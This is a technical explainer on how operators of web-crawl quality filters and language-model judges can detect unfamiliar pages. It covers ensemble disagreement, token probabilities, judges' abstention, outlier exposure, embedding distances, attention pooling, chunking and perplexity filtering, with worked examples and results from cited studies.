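The FineWeb-Edu classifier has no class probabilities to inspect, because it is a regressor, a model that returns a single number on a continuous scale. One remedy is to train an ensemble of several regressors for the same task, each with a different random start or a different sample of the training pages. The detector score is the spread of their ratings. With M models, ratings s_1 to s_M and mean s̄, the usual measure is the standard deviation:

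σ = √( (1/M) Σ_m (s_m − s̄)² )

Suppose five regressors rate a physics lesson 3.1, 3.0, 3.2, 2.9 and 3.3, and rate the spoon catalogue 1.2, 4.6, 2.9, 4.4 and 2.4. Both pages average 3.1 and pass a cut-off of 3. The standard deviation is 0.14 for the lesson and 1.27 for the catalogue, so only the catalogue's rating looks unreliable.

Disagreement among models can reveal unusual pages because training makes the models agree on pages similar to the training pages but lets them differ elsewhere. This works only if the models extrapolate differently. Linear models built on the same fixed embeddings and trained on the same pages end up with nearly the same weights, so they agree almost everywhere, including on pages that none of them can score reliably. Training the models on different pages helps, but each extra model adds to the compute needed to score the crawl.

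Disagreement also has ordinary causes. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a labelled web corpus, six people classified 1,150 web documents by subject, type, depth of reasoning and education level. Each agreed more with two strong language models than with the other five people. The documents weren't chosen for being unusual, so the disagreement probably reflects how hard such labels are to apply.

Language models also disagree most about middling cases. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models identified 85% to 97% of unreliable news sites. Of the sites that experts placed in the middle category, two models rated 75% and 66% unreliable, while the third split them almost evenly. A detector based on disagreement would flag many of these sites even if every model's training data covered them well.

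A disagreement score can stay low even when the models are wrong, because models that learned from similar text can share a mistake. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, revised 2025) compared nine language models from three companies. The models' ratings of news sites had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

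### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model acting as judge chooses each token of its output from a probability distribution. If the software exposes those probabilities, an operator can read the ones for "0" to "5" at the point where the rating appears. Two pages can have the same most likely rating, 3, but different distributions. For example, one page might have a probability of 0.92 for "3" and 0.04 each for "2" and "4", while the other has 0.25 for "1", 0.10 for "2", 0.40 for "3", 0.20 for "4" and 0.05 for "5". The entropies are 0.33 and 1.42, so the second rating is much less certain. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that such probabilities carry useful statistical information that the label alone leaves out.

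If the evaluation model writes an explanation before its rating, the explanation largely determines the rating. After the words "a thin page of little value", a low number is almost certain, even if the explanation was arbitrary. A high probability on the rating token may then show only that the number matches the explanation.

A broader measure covers the whole reply. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each token as a classification over the model's entire vocabulary, which lets them reuse detectors designed for classifiers. Their baseline is the perplexity of the model's answer (not of the page it read):

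perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t) )

Here T is the number of tokens and p(y_t) is the probability the model assigned to token t given the preceding text. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, perplexity separated a small Llama model's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.63. A second score, which estimates how far the model's internal representation would have to move before a different token became the most likely, reached 0.69. Both figures are modest, and they are only indirect evidence about evaluation models scoring unusual pages because they measure how well the scores detect wrong answers to ordinary questions.

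Operators who can't see token probabilities can ask the judge the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and measure the spread of its answers as they would for an ensemble. Taking ten samples per page requires about ten times as much computation. The randomness is essential. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) ran its judges at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness, and repeating a failed request to a local model reproduced the same failure.

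A model can give stable ratings that depend little on the evidence. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) asked models to rate answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 10. Across three runs, GPT-5 mini's ratings had a variance of only 0.4. Yet when the researchers replaced the image with a black rectangle, the model kept approving answers it could not check, and its ratings fell by an average of just 11% of the largest possible drop.

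An operator can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and uses only a few extra tokens, but the percentage is generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities or its record of being right. The wording of an explanation can be as informative. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* reports that Llama introduced its wrong guesses from domain names with "appears to be". A pipeline that stores only the ratings would lose this hint.

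### Whether judges decline when they should

The most direct approach is to give the judge the option of answering that it cannot assess a page. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025), which used language models to check a text classifier's predictions, suggests offering "refuse classification" alongside the most likely labels, because a refusal is otherwise hard to recognise in the model's output. The option is useful only if judges choose it at the right times, and tests of whether they do, on several kinds of material, give mixed results.

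Yang and Menczer gave nine models only the domain names of 7,523 news sites and told them to return −1 if they had no knowledge of a site. Larger models declined more often than smaller ones from the same company, and all models declined more often on less popular sites. All nine models rated 41% of the sites. But a manual check of 200 sites found that some models rated sites they had failed to identify. For the sites the models did rate, agreement with the experts showed no clear link to popularity.

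A web page gives a judge more information than a domain name does, but fluent text can hide a lack of essential evidence. Lee and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with an "N/A" option for three judges. The table shows how often each judge chose it.

| Change to the material | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and image both removed | 87% | 96% | 20% |
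| Question removed | 52% | 51% | 4% |
| Image blacked out | 9% | 16% | 5% |
| Unrelated image substituted | 4% | 45% | 9% |
| Unrelated question substituted | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Harmless changes | 0% | 0.5% or less | 0.5% or less |

The judges almost never declined to rate an answer after a harmless change, so giving them the option to decline lost very few usable ratings. The two general-purpose models also declined when nearly everything was missing, but they mostly failed to decline when one essential part was missing and the rest still read well. GPT-5 mini rated 91% of the answers whose image was black, and its ratings were nearly the same as with the original image. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, declined least often when material was missing.

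Some of these figures should be read generously. GPT-5 mini never declined to give a rating when the question was unrelated, but it cut its ratings almost to the minimum, which is reasonable for an answer to the wrong question. The prompt also offered "N/A" for an instruction or response that was unclear or couldn't be assessed, but didn't specifically mention a missing image. When the researchers removed the "N/A" option and told GPT-5 mini to inspect each part of the material in turn, its average rating reduction for a black image rose from 11% to 37% of the largest possible drop. For a web page with missing content, though, "cannot be judged" is a better answer than a low rating, for the same reason that a failed fetch should get no score.

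Judges can also ignore an option to report conflicting evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges noticed when answers cited Internet technical standards that had been replaced. Each judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards. In some runs it also saw an official-looking record from which the researchers had deleted the replacement. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

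| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges made no comment on most of the faults they missed. The researchers then added a code meaning that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, and the other three judges used it rarely or never. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but the false alarms also returned. A pipeline that shows its judge a reassuring note about a site, such as "established domain", could suppress doubts in a similar way.

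Better reasoning doesn't guarantee better abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested language models on questions with no answer, counting a reply as an abstention only if it expressed real uncertainty or pointed out the problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that extra training in reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average and that larger models did little better than smaller ones. The result for size seems to conflict with Yang and Menczer's finding, but recognising an unknown name, as their task required, is easier than noticing that a well-formed question lacks a necessary fact. Models have improved quickly since 2025, so an operator should test the current judge on pages with known gaps before relying on its abstentions.

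A missing rating can mean that the judge failed to reply properly rather than that it declined to rate the page. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, the gaps in the local judges' results came from replies that the software couldn't parse, and these gaps clustered in particular judges and criteria. *WebCoderBench* (2026), which evaluates web pages written by AI, found pages whose code repeated one character for hundreds of thousands of tokens, after which the judge no longer followed its instructions. Other pages never finished loading. The benchmark left such cases out of its averages instead of scoring them as zero. A page-scoring pipeline needs separate codes for "the judge declined" and "the judge failed to reply properly", because the second may need only a retry.

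### Training with examples of outsiders

All the methods so far take the evaluation model as it is. If the operator can retrain the model, it can also learn from pages outside its task. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second set of examples, the outliers, and train the classifier to be undecided about them. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is:

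L = average over training pages of [ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) ]

The first term falls as the model gives a higher probability to the correct class y of a training page x. The second is smallest when the model gives an outlier x′ the same probability, 1/K, for every class. With two classes, an outlier adds 2.02 to the average if its probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, but only 0.69 if both are 0.5. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. After training, the detector is again the maximum softmax probability, which should now be low for unfamiliar pages.

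Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers for three text classifiers, then tested the classifiers on unfamiliar text from other collections. The AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.977 for a classifier of newsgroup postings, from 0.821 to 0.993 for one that sorted questions by type, and from 0.616 to 0.893 for one that judged film reviews. They chose λ so that accuracy on the original task barely changed.

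The method depends on the model applying what it learns from the chosen outliers to future unusual pages. The outliers needn't closely resemble those pages. Replacing Wikipedia with old books as the source of outliers gave almost the same result for film reviews, and a classifier for images of house numbers got better at detecting emojis after training with natural photographs. But the outliers must be varied and realistic. In another image test, performance improved as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30 and then levelled off, and the classifier learned little from familiar images with added noise.

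The text experiments also worked better when the researchers processed the outliers to look more like the training data. Otherwise the classifier could learn to recognize outliers by an easy cue. For example, if an operator's outlier pages came from a different extractor and still had their menus, the model might learn to be less confident about any page with a menu. It would then have low confidence on ordinary pages with leftover menus and high confidence on a clean page of an entirely new kind.

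Choosing outliers for the web is hard because nobody can predict what will turn up. In *PnPOOD*, Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig (2021) used a language model to generate outliers close to the edge of the familiar topics. A classifier trained on sports postings and tested on computer postings had an AUROC of 0.63 with no outliers, 0.82 with real postings on other topics as outliers, and 0.89 with the generated text. They also warn that a general outlier collection may overlap with the training topics or with the test's supposedly unfamiliar topics. Overlap with the training topics makes the model less confident on pages it should recognize, and overlap with the test topics makes the test too easy. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), a study of images, notes that outlier exposure has difficulty when the familiar data are highly diverse, as a web crawl's pages usually are.

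Two variants change what the model learns. Liu and colleagues train for a gap in energy, penalising familiar images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. In their image tests, this reduced the average FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. *SELFOOD* (Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues, 2023) uses no outliers. It trains a document classifier so that, for each label, documents with that label score higher than documents with other labels. Sports articles, for example, serve as outsiders for the politics label. This assumes that a new kind of document will score on each label much as documents with other labels do.

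In a two-class quality filter, outlier exposure pushes the scores of unfamiliar pages towards 0.5. Familiar pages of middling quality also score about 0.5, so the operator can't tell the two apart from the score. A filter that keeps only the top-ranked pages would discard both.

### Adding a "none of these" class

An extra class lets a quality filter distinguish middling pages from pages unlike any it was trained to rate. The operator adds output K+1 to a classifier with K classes, labels the outliers "none of these" and trains the classifier in the usual way. The probability p_(K+1) is the detector score, which an operator can read without understanding logits.

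This design makes a stronger assumption than outlier exposure. Outlier exposure trains the classifier not to assign unfamiliar pages confidently to any existing class, whereas this design requires it to assign them to the extra class, so future unusual pages must share features with the collected ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with such a class detected unfamiliar inputs less well than ordinary classifiers, even when both were trained on outliers. If the workshop's crawler operator had filled the class with spam and machine code, the classifier would have learned their features. The spoon catalogue has neither set of features, so the classifier could still assign most of the probability to "news" or "forum thread".

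## Measuring how far a page lies from known pages

A distance-based detector compares each new page with pages like those the evaluation model learned from, and gives a higher detector score to pages that are further from them. Unlike a "none of these" class, it doesn't need a collection of unusual pages.

### From embedding to distance

The operator starts with a reference set, ideally a sample of the evaluation model's own training pages. The detector uses an embedding model to embed each of these pages and stores the results. It then embeds every new page with the same model, measures how far the new embedding lies from the stored ones, and flags the page if the distance exceeds a threshold. Operators commonly choose the threshold that accepts 95% of the calibration set.

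This procedure doesn't use the evaluation model's output, so it works for regressors and language-model judges as well as classifiers. But the result depends heavily on the reference set. Companies rarely publish the training pages of a commercial judge. An operator who uses a sample of the crawl instead will find pages that are unusual for the crawl, which may not be the ones that differ from the judge's training pages. The reference pages must go through the same extractor as the new pages.

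### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest measure is the distance from a page to the average of the reference set. Ordinary distance gives every direction equal weight, although embeddings spread out much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let μ be the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance of an embedding x is then:

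d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the coordinates vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, each divided by that coordinate's variance. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. A page at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 3² / 4 = 2.25. A page at (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5² / 0.25 = 9, although its ordinary distance from the mean is half that of the first page. The second page is more unusual because reference pages rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction. If the reference pages followed a normal distribution, 95% of them would have a squared distance below 5.99, and a threshold at that value would accept the first page and flag the second.

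When the reference pages have class labels, the detector can calculate a mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest one, as *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) does. This helps because a single mean describes a mixed collection badly. For example, if embeddings lie on a line, with shops clustered around −3, forums around 3 and an overall mean of 0, a page at 0 gets the lowest possible distance from that mean even though no reference page is near it.

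Estimating the covariance matrix also requires many reference pages. With 1,024 coordinates, a common size, the matrix has no inverse unless the reference set contains more than 1,024 pages, and estimates from only slightly more are unstable.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the reference set. It scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance from the new page's embedding, z, to the k-th closest embedding in the reference set, z₍ₖ₎:

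s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A page midway between the shops and the forums would now get a high score, because it has no close neighbours.

The choice of k affects which pages look familiar. If the reference set contains five craft catalogues and k is 10, the spoon catalogue's tenth-nearest neighbour must be another kind of page, so every craft catalogue will look remote. If k is 3, three near-copies of a strange page in the reference set are enough to make the next copy look familiar.

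The local outlier factor addresses the first problem by comparing the density of pages around the new page with the density around its neighbours. A craft catalogue in a sparse region can then pass, because its neighbours are far apart too. However, it can flag a page just outside a very tight cluster, such as thousands of pages made from one template, even if the page is nearly identical to them.

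### One-class methods and isolation forests

One-class methods learn a boundary around the reference set. A one-class support vector machine maps the embeddings into a space with many more dimensions and finds the flat surface that separates them from the origin by the widest margin. New pages on the origin's side count as unusual. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map the reference pages into the smallest possible sphere, then scores each new page by its squared distance from the sphere's centre.

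An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a page from the others, without computing distances. It builds many decision trees, each by repeatedly picking a coordinate and a cutting point at random and dividing the pages in two. A page with unusual values tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while a page similar to many others tends to need more. The fewer cuts a page needs on average across the trees, the higher its detector score.

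The choice between these detectors often matters less than the choice of embedding. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested twelve detectors on collections that included emails, text messages, film reviews and encyclopaedia entries. With embeddings from large language models, the deep-learning detectors did no better than nearest neighbours or the one-class support vector machine.

Their results also show that these embeddings mostly separate texts by subject. In five of the tests, one class of encyclopaedia entry was familiar and four other classes were not. Averaged over the detectors, the best embedding in each of these tests had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. In another test, positive film reviews were familiar and negative ones were not, and every embedding's average was between 0.44 and 0.56, close to chance. If the same holds for web pages, a distance-based detector will detect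 a page on a new topic much more readily than a careless page on a familiar one. Some researchers argue that feature distance is the wrong measure altogether.

### How averaging hides a strange passage

A language model produces an embedding for each token, so a detector that needs one embedding per page has to combine them. This step is called pooling, and the usual method is to take the mean. Xiao and Fan also tried using only the final token's embedding, and neither method was always better. When psychology abstracts were familiar and abstracts from other fields were not, one version of the Mistral language model had an average AUROC of 0.64 with the final token and 0.40 with the mean. A version of Llama 3 had 0.56 with the final token and 0.64 with the mean.

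On a long page, averaging can hide a strange passage almost completely. Suppose a page has 40 passages, 39 of them exactly at the reference mean in the two-coordinate example and one at (0, 1.5). The strange passage has a squared distance of 9, but the page's average, (0, 0.0375), has a squared distance of about 0.006. A detector fitted to page averages would account for the smaller spread of those averages, but even if passages varied independently, the squared distance would rise only to 9/40, or 0.225.

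Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derived a general rule for this effect. Take k sentence embeddings of length 1. Let P be the average cosine distance between pairs of them (0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle), and let M be their average cosine distance from the pooled embedding. Then:

M = 1 − √( 1 − P · (k − 1) / k )

M is 0.05 for ten sentences on one subject, with P = 0.1, and 0.26 for ten varied sentences, with P = 0.5. The pooled embedding therefore represents each of the varied sentences less well. Real models process the whole text together rather than simply averaging sentence embeddings, so the researchers tested the rule on groups of ten sentences from scientific papers. The two measures still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

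They also proved that pooling randomly chosen sentences brings the embeddings of different texts closer together, and that pooling more sentences strengthens the effect. Long pages on many subjects may therefore look alike to a detector, whatever they contain.

### Pooling with attention

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replaced the average with a weighted one that can give a few tokens most of the influence. They start from the fact that a squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over directions in the embedding space. For each direction w_j, the ordinary method measures how far the page's average lies from the reference mean. AP-OOD first gives each token embedding z_s its own weight for that direction:

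a_s = e^(β w_j·z_s) / Σ_t e^(β w_j·z_t)

It uses these weights to calculate a pooled embedding z̄_j for the page. It then pools all the tokens of the reference set in the same way to get μ_j, and adds up the squared differences:

d² = Σ_j (w_j·z̄_j − w_j·μ_j)²

The constant β controls how concentrated the weights are. If β is 0, all tokens count equally, and the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance when there are as many directions as coordinates. Suppose one of 40 tokens has a value of 4 along w_j and the others have 0. With β = 0, the pooled value is 0.1. With β = 1, the unusual token gets 58% of the weight and the pooled value is 2.33. A token with a value of −4 would get almost no weight, so detecting it would require another direction.

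The method learns its directions from familiar text by minimising the average d² minus Σ_j log ‖w_j‖². The first term keeps familiar texts close to the reference values, and the second stops the directions from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero.

In a small constructed example, each familiar text has two tokens, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The tokens in both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so Mahalanobis distance on the averages can't separate them. AP-OOD, using a variant of attention suited to two dimensions, separates them perfectly.

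### Results on news summarisation

The main test used PEGASUS, a summarising model trained on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles. Hofmann and colleagues fitted each distance-based detector to familiar articles, then tested it on four other collections. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom are near OOD because they contain articles from other news publishers. Reddit posts and Samsum's chat dialogues are far OOD. The table gives FPR95, the share of unfamiliar texts accepted. "Input" means embeddings of the text given to PEGASUS, and "output" means embeddings produced while it generated the summary. For perplexity and entropy, "output" means the probabilities of the summary's tokens.

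| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Samsum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Input: nearest neighbours | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% | 60.6% |
| Input: Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| Input: AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Output: perplexity | 77.8% | 79.4% | 48.3% | 47.4% | 63.2% |
| Output: entropy | 79.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% | 50.8% | 56.3% |
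| Output: Mahalanobis | 89.5% | 49.1% | 12.3% | 15.3% | 41.5% |
| Output: nearest neighbours | 73.4% | 54.3% | 17.3% | 11.0% | 39.0% |
| Output: Deep SVDD | 77.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% | 21.7% | 32.3% |
| Output: AP-OOD | 29.6% | 28.2% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 16.3% |

On input embeddings, Mahalanobis distance caught nearly all the chats and Reddit posts but accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The nearest-neighbour method used a cutoff that rejected the most remote 5% of familiar articles. It accepted 99.4% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is worse than rejecting 5% of them at random. AP-OOD accepted 12.9% of them.

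A model can fail on articles from a different publisher. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Mahalanobis distance would have looked almost perfect if tested only on far-OOD data, even though it missed most of the articles that cause this failure.

AP-OOD learned only from familiar articles in this test, but the researchers chose its settings, including β, by how well it detected text from the web corpus C4. This gave it some indirect help from unfamiliar text, though that probably doesn't explain its whole lead. In a separate test with the other settings fixed, its mean FPR95 on input embeddings was 58.6% with β = 0 and ranged from 4.0% to 25.4% with the five positive values tried. Even the worst of those five results is slightly better than Deep SVDD's 27.8%.

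Outlier texts helped much more when the detectors could train on them. With 10,000 C4 texts as outliers, AP-OOD's mean FPR95 fell to 0.1%. But a plain classifier trained to separate familiar articles from C4 texts reached 1.0%, so an operator with a good collection of outliers may not need AP-OOD.

AP-OOD performed much worse on broader or harder material. For English-to-French translation, its mean FPR95 was 75% on input embeddings and 70% on output embeddings, compared with 80% and 77% for the next best methods. The researchers also tested Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. AP-OOD accepted only 1.5% of the unfamiliar tweets, but 57% of the clinical records, 88% of the posts from the forum 4chan and 91% of the companies' annual reports. Its mean of 56% was only slightly better than perplexity's 59%. A filter trained on a whole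 web crawl is more like Pythia than like a summariser trained on one publisher's articles, so these figures better indicate how well it might perform.

AP-OOD also does little to help a human reviewer find the strange passage. When the researchers examined which tokens received the most weight, they found it hard to trace a text's unusualness to any small group of tokens.

### Splitting pages into chunks

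An operator can instead split each page into chunks of a few hundred tokens, embed them separately and use the most unusual chunk's score for the whole page. In the earlier example with 40 passages, the detector score would then be 9. This also covers text beyond the embedding model's length limit, and a reviewer can see which chunk to check.

The same problem occurs in search when one relevant paragraph sits in a long document. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) measures how much of the best chunk's lead over the average chunk, in similarity to a query, is lost when the whole document is embedded. If the best chunk has a similarity of 0.8, the average chunk 0.4 and the whole document 0.5, the loss is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.4), or 75%. The loss can be negative, because a document embedding sometimes combines evidence from several chunks and matches the query better than any of them.

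A page that mixes legal advice with recipes may be unusual even if every chunk is familiar, because no reference page combines them. It therefore makes sense to score the whole page as well as its chunks. *DiFA* (2026), which looks for unusual text at the token level, warns that a single document embedding with a fixed detector may be sensitive to the subject area and the type of anomaly.

Scoring a page by its highest chunk score makes long pages look more unusual. If a threshold accepts 95% of familiar chunks and chunks vary independently, a familiar page with 40 chunks has a 13% chance of passing (0.95⁴⁰). The effect is smaller in practice because chunks of the same page tend to be alike. The operator should still set the threshold using the highest chunk scores of familiar pages of similar length.

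### The cost of searching

Nearest-neighbour search takes more computation and memory as the reference set grows. An exact search of 100,000 embeddings with 1,024 coordinates each takes about 100 million multiplications, and storing the embeddings takes about 0.4 gigabytes. Computing a Mahalanobis distance takes about one million multiplications regardless of the size of the reference set, because the detector needs to store only the set's mean and covariance matrix.

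At this size, the search takes much less computation than producing the embedding. An embedding model with 200 million parameters performs roughly 100 billion multiplications on a 512-token text, and an exact search would need about 100 million stored embeddings to match that. Chunking brings the number of embeddings closer to this level. Splitting a million reference pages into 40 chunks each gives 40 million embeddings, which would fill about 160 gigabytes.

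An operator can speed up the search by grouping the stored embeddings into clusters and searching only the clusters nearest the new page. This sometimes misses the true nearest neighbours and returns more distant ones, which makes the page look slightly more unusual than it is. Storing only a random sample of the reference set also makes the search faster, but rare kinds of page may lose all their close neighbours. If a reference set contains five craft catalogues, a 10% sample will miss all five more often than not.

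AP-OOD doesn't search stored pages either, but it takes longer than Mahalanobis distance. On a batch of 32 texts, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 for Mahalanobis distance and 28 for PEGASUS to embed the texts. Generating the summaries took about 35 seconds, so skipping even a few would save far more time than the detector uses. A quality filter doesn't generate text, so skipping pages would save much less time, while the same detector would add roughly a quarter to the filter's embedding time.

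### Fine-tuned or untouched embeddings

Operators also have to decide which model should produce the embeddings. They can use a pretrained language model as it is or after fine-tuning, which means further training on the evaluation task. Fine-tuned embeddings require no extra computation if the evaluation model already calculates them, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which kind detects unfamiliar text better.

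Early studies usually fine-tuned the model first. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) fine-tuned models to sort users' requests by purpose, then measured distances between the resulting embeddings. Uppaal and colleagues later found that embeddings from a model without fine-tuning could work far better. They used newsgroup postings as familiar text and seven collections from other tasks, including film reviews and image captions, as unfamiliar text. With Mahalanobis distance, RoBERTa without fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 0% on six collections and 1.2% on the seventh. After ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics, its FPR95 ranged from 9% to 29%.

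But the fine-tuned model did better when the familiar and unfamiliar text came from the same source. With some categories of news story as familiar and others as unfamiliar, FPR95 was 94% without fine-tuning and 47% with it.

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a wider comparison. They tested covariate shift with film reviews and toxic comments from different sources, and semantic shift with news topics and user requests from classes not used in training. The table gives average FPR95, which the paper calls FAR95. Arora and colleagues use the name FAR95 for the reverse convention.

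| Detector | Covariate shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Untouched embeddings, Mahalanobis | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Untouched embeddings, nearest neighbours | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuned embeddings, Mahalanobis | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned embeddings, nearest neighbours | 81.0% | 32.8% |
| GNOME, which combines both embeddings | 36.9% | 36.1% |

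The two teams' findings are consistent. Before fine-tuning, texts from one source form a single cluster, so texts from another source fall outside it, but new topics from the same source overlap with old ones. Fine-tuning splits the cluster by class. New topics then tend to fall outside the class clusters, while differences in style and source shrink because they don't help with the task.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by checking what information the embeddings retained as fine-tuning continued. Small classifiers became worse at recovering a text's length and detecting swapped words from the embeddings, and detection of covariate shift worsened at the same time. Three training techniques meant to preserve the original features each improved covariate shift detection. The best one reduced FPR95 under covariate shift from 81% to 60%, but raised it under semantic shift from 34%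 to 42%.

Differences in text length also make some of the successes of untouched embeddings look less impressive. In one pair of film-review collections, reviews averaged 19 tokens in one and 230 in the other, so a word count could separate them. Mahalanobis distance was far from perfect on the two toxic-comment tests. It accepted 44% and 74% of unfamiliar texts as familiar with untouched embeddings, and 88% and 96% with fine-tuned ones.

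Missing a covariate shift isn't always a fault in a web-page filter. Chen and colleagues argue for rejecting shifted texts because accuracy tends to fall on them, but the film-review classifier that Arora and colleagues tested was just as accurate on Yelp reviews. If a moderation model handles terse product descriptions well, a detector that ignores their style will wrongly hold back fewer shop pages.

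GNOME is a compromise for when the operator doesn't know which kind of shift to expect. It calculates Mahalanobis distance with both sets of embeddings, then puts the two distances on the same scale by subtracting each one's average on familiar texts and dividing by its standard deviation. The final score is the mean of the two results. GNOME was slightly worse than the best single detector for each kind of shift, but its overall average was 36.5%, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method, where lower is better. GNOME requires a second model pass for every page.

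Detection also depends on the type and amount of fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) improved detection by adapting a model to familiar text without class labels. Uppaal and colleagues followed a similar adaptation with training on labels. Their AUROC for detecting one unfamiliar collection fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten, so they suggest stopping early. Freezing the embeddings and training only a final classifier would preserve detection, but in their test this approach had a classification accuracy of only 61%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning.

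Some of the disagreement may also come from measuring distance at only one layer of the model. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) calculated distances at every layer, on more than 180 pairs of text collections in four languages, and found that the last layer, the usual choice, was rarely the best. With cosine similarity to the closest training text as the score, the last layer had an average AUROC of 0.92. The best way of combining all the layers reached 0.99, although the researchers tried many combinations, so some of that lead may be luck. The most dependable way to combine the layers was an isolation forest, which improved results for every type of distance tested.

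The researchers left out changes of language because every method detected them easily. So a detector with an English reference set would probably flag the Welsh half of the spoon catalogue, whichever embeddings the operator chose. The researchers also warn that such detectors can remove texts the classifier would have handled well.

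## Measuring how surprising a page's text is

A language model can test how familiar a page is directly from its text, without comparing embeddings. It assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it. A model trained on the evaluation model's training pages should predict similar pages fairly well and strange ones less well.

### Perplexity

Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. The formula is the same as for a language model's answer, but is applied to the page's tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If it had given every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

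Some evidence suggests that perplexity reflects the text a model was trained on. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested OLMo, a family of language models whose training text is public, and found that a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences appeared in that text. The statements were short, and web pages have complications that short statements mostly don't have.

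### The CCNet filter

The best-known use of perplexity on web pages is the last step of CCNet, the pipeline that discards pages with no clear language. Wenzek and colleagues trained a small 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model estimates each token's probability from the four tokens before it, mainly by counting sequences in the training text. The pipeline computes the perplexity of each paragraph, then sorts each language's pages into three equal parts called head, middle and tail. The head holds the pages most like Wikipedia.

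The cut-offs differ by language because perplexities from different models aren't comparable. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one, so a Gujarati page may look surprising only because its model had so little training text. Setting the cut-offs at percentiles avoids this problem, but it always puts a third of a crawl's pages in the tail.

The filter is fast. Each worker process handled about 40 pages a second, and the language model took 13% of the computing time, or roughly 3 milliseconds per page. Splitting the text into tokens took another 8.

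Wenzek and colleagues found perplexity a fairly good proxy for quality. Word embeddings trained on the English head scored 77.9% on a set of word-analogy questions, compared with 62.0% for those trained on the tail. But the tail also held valid text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, so they didn't remove any text based on perplexity.

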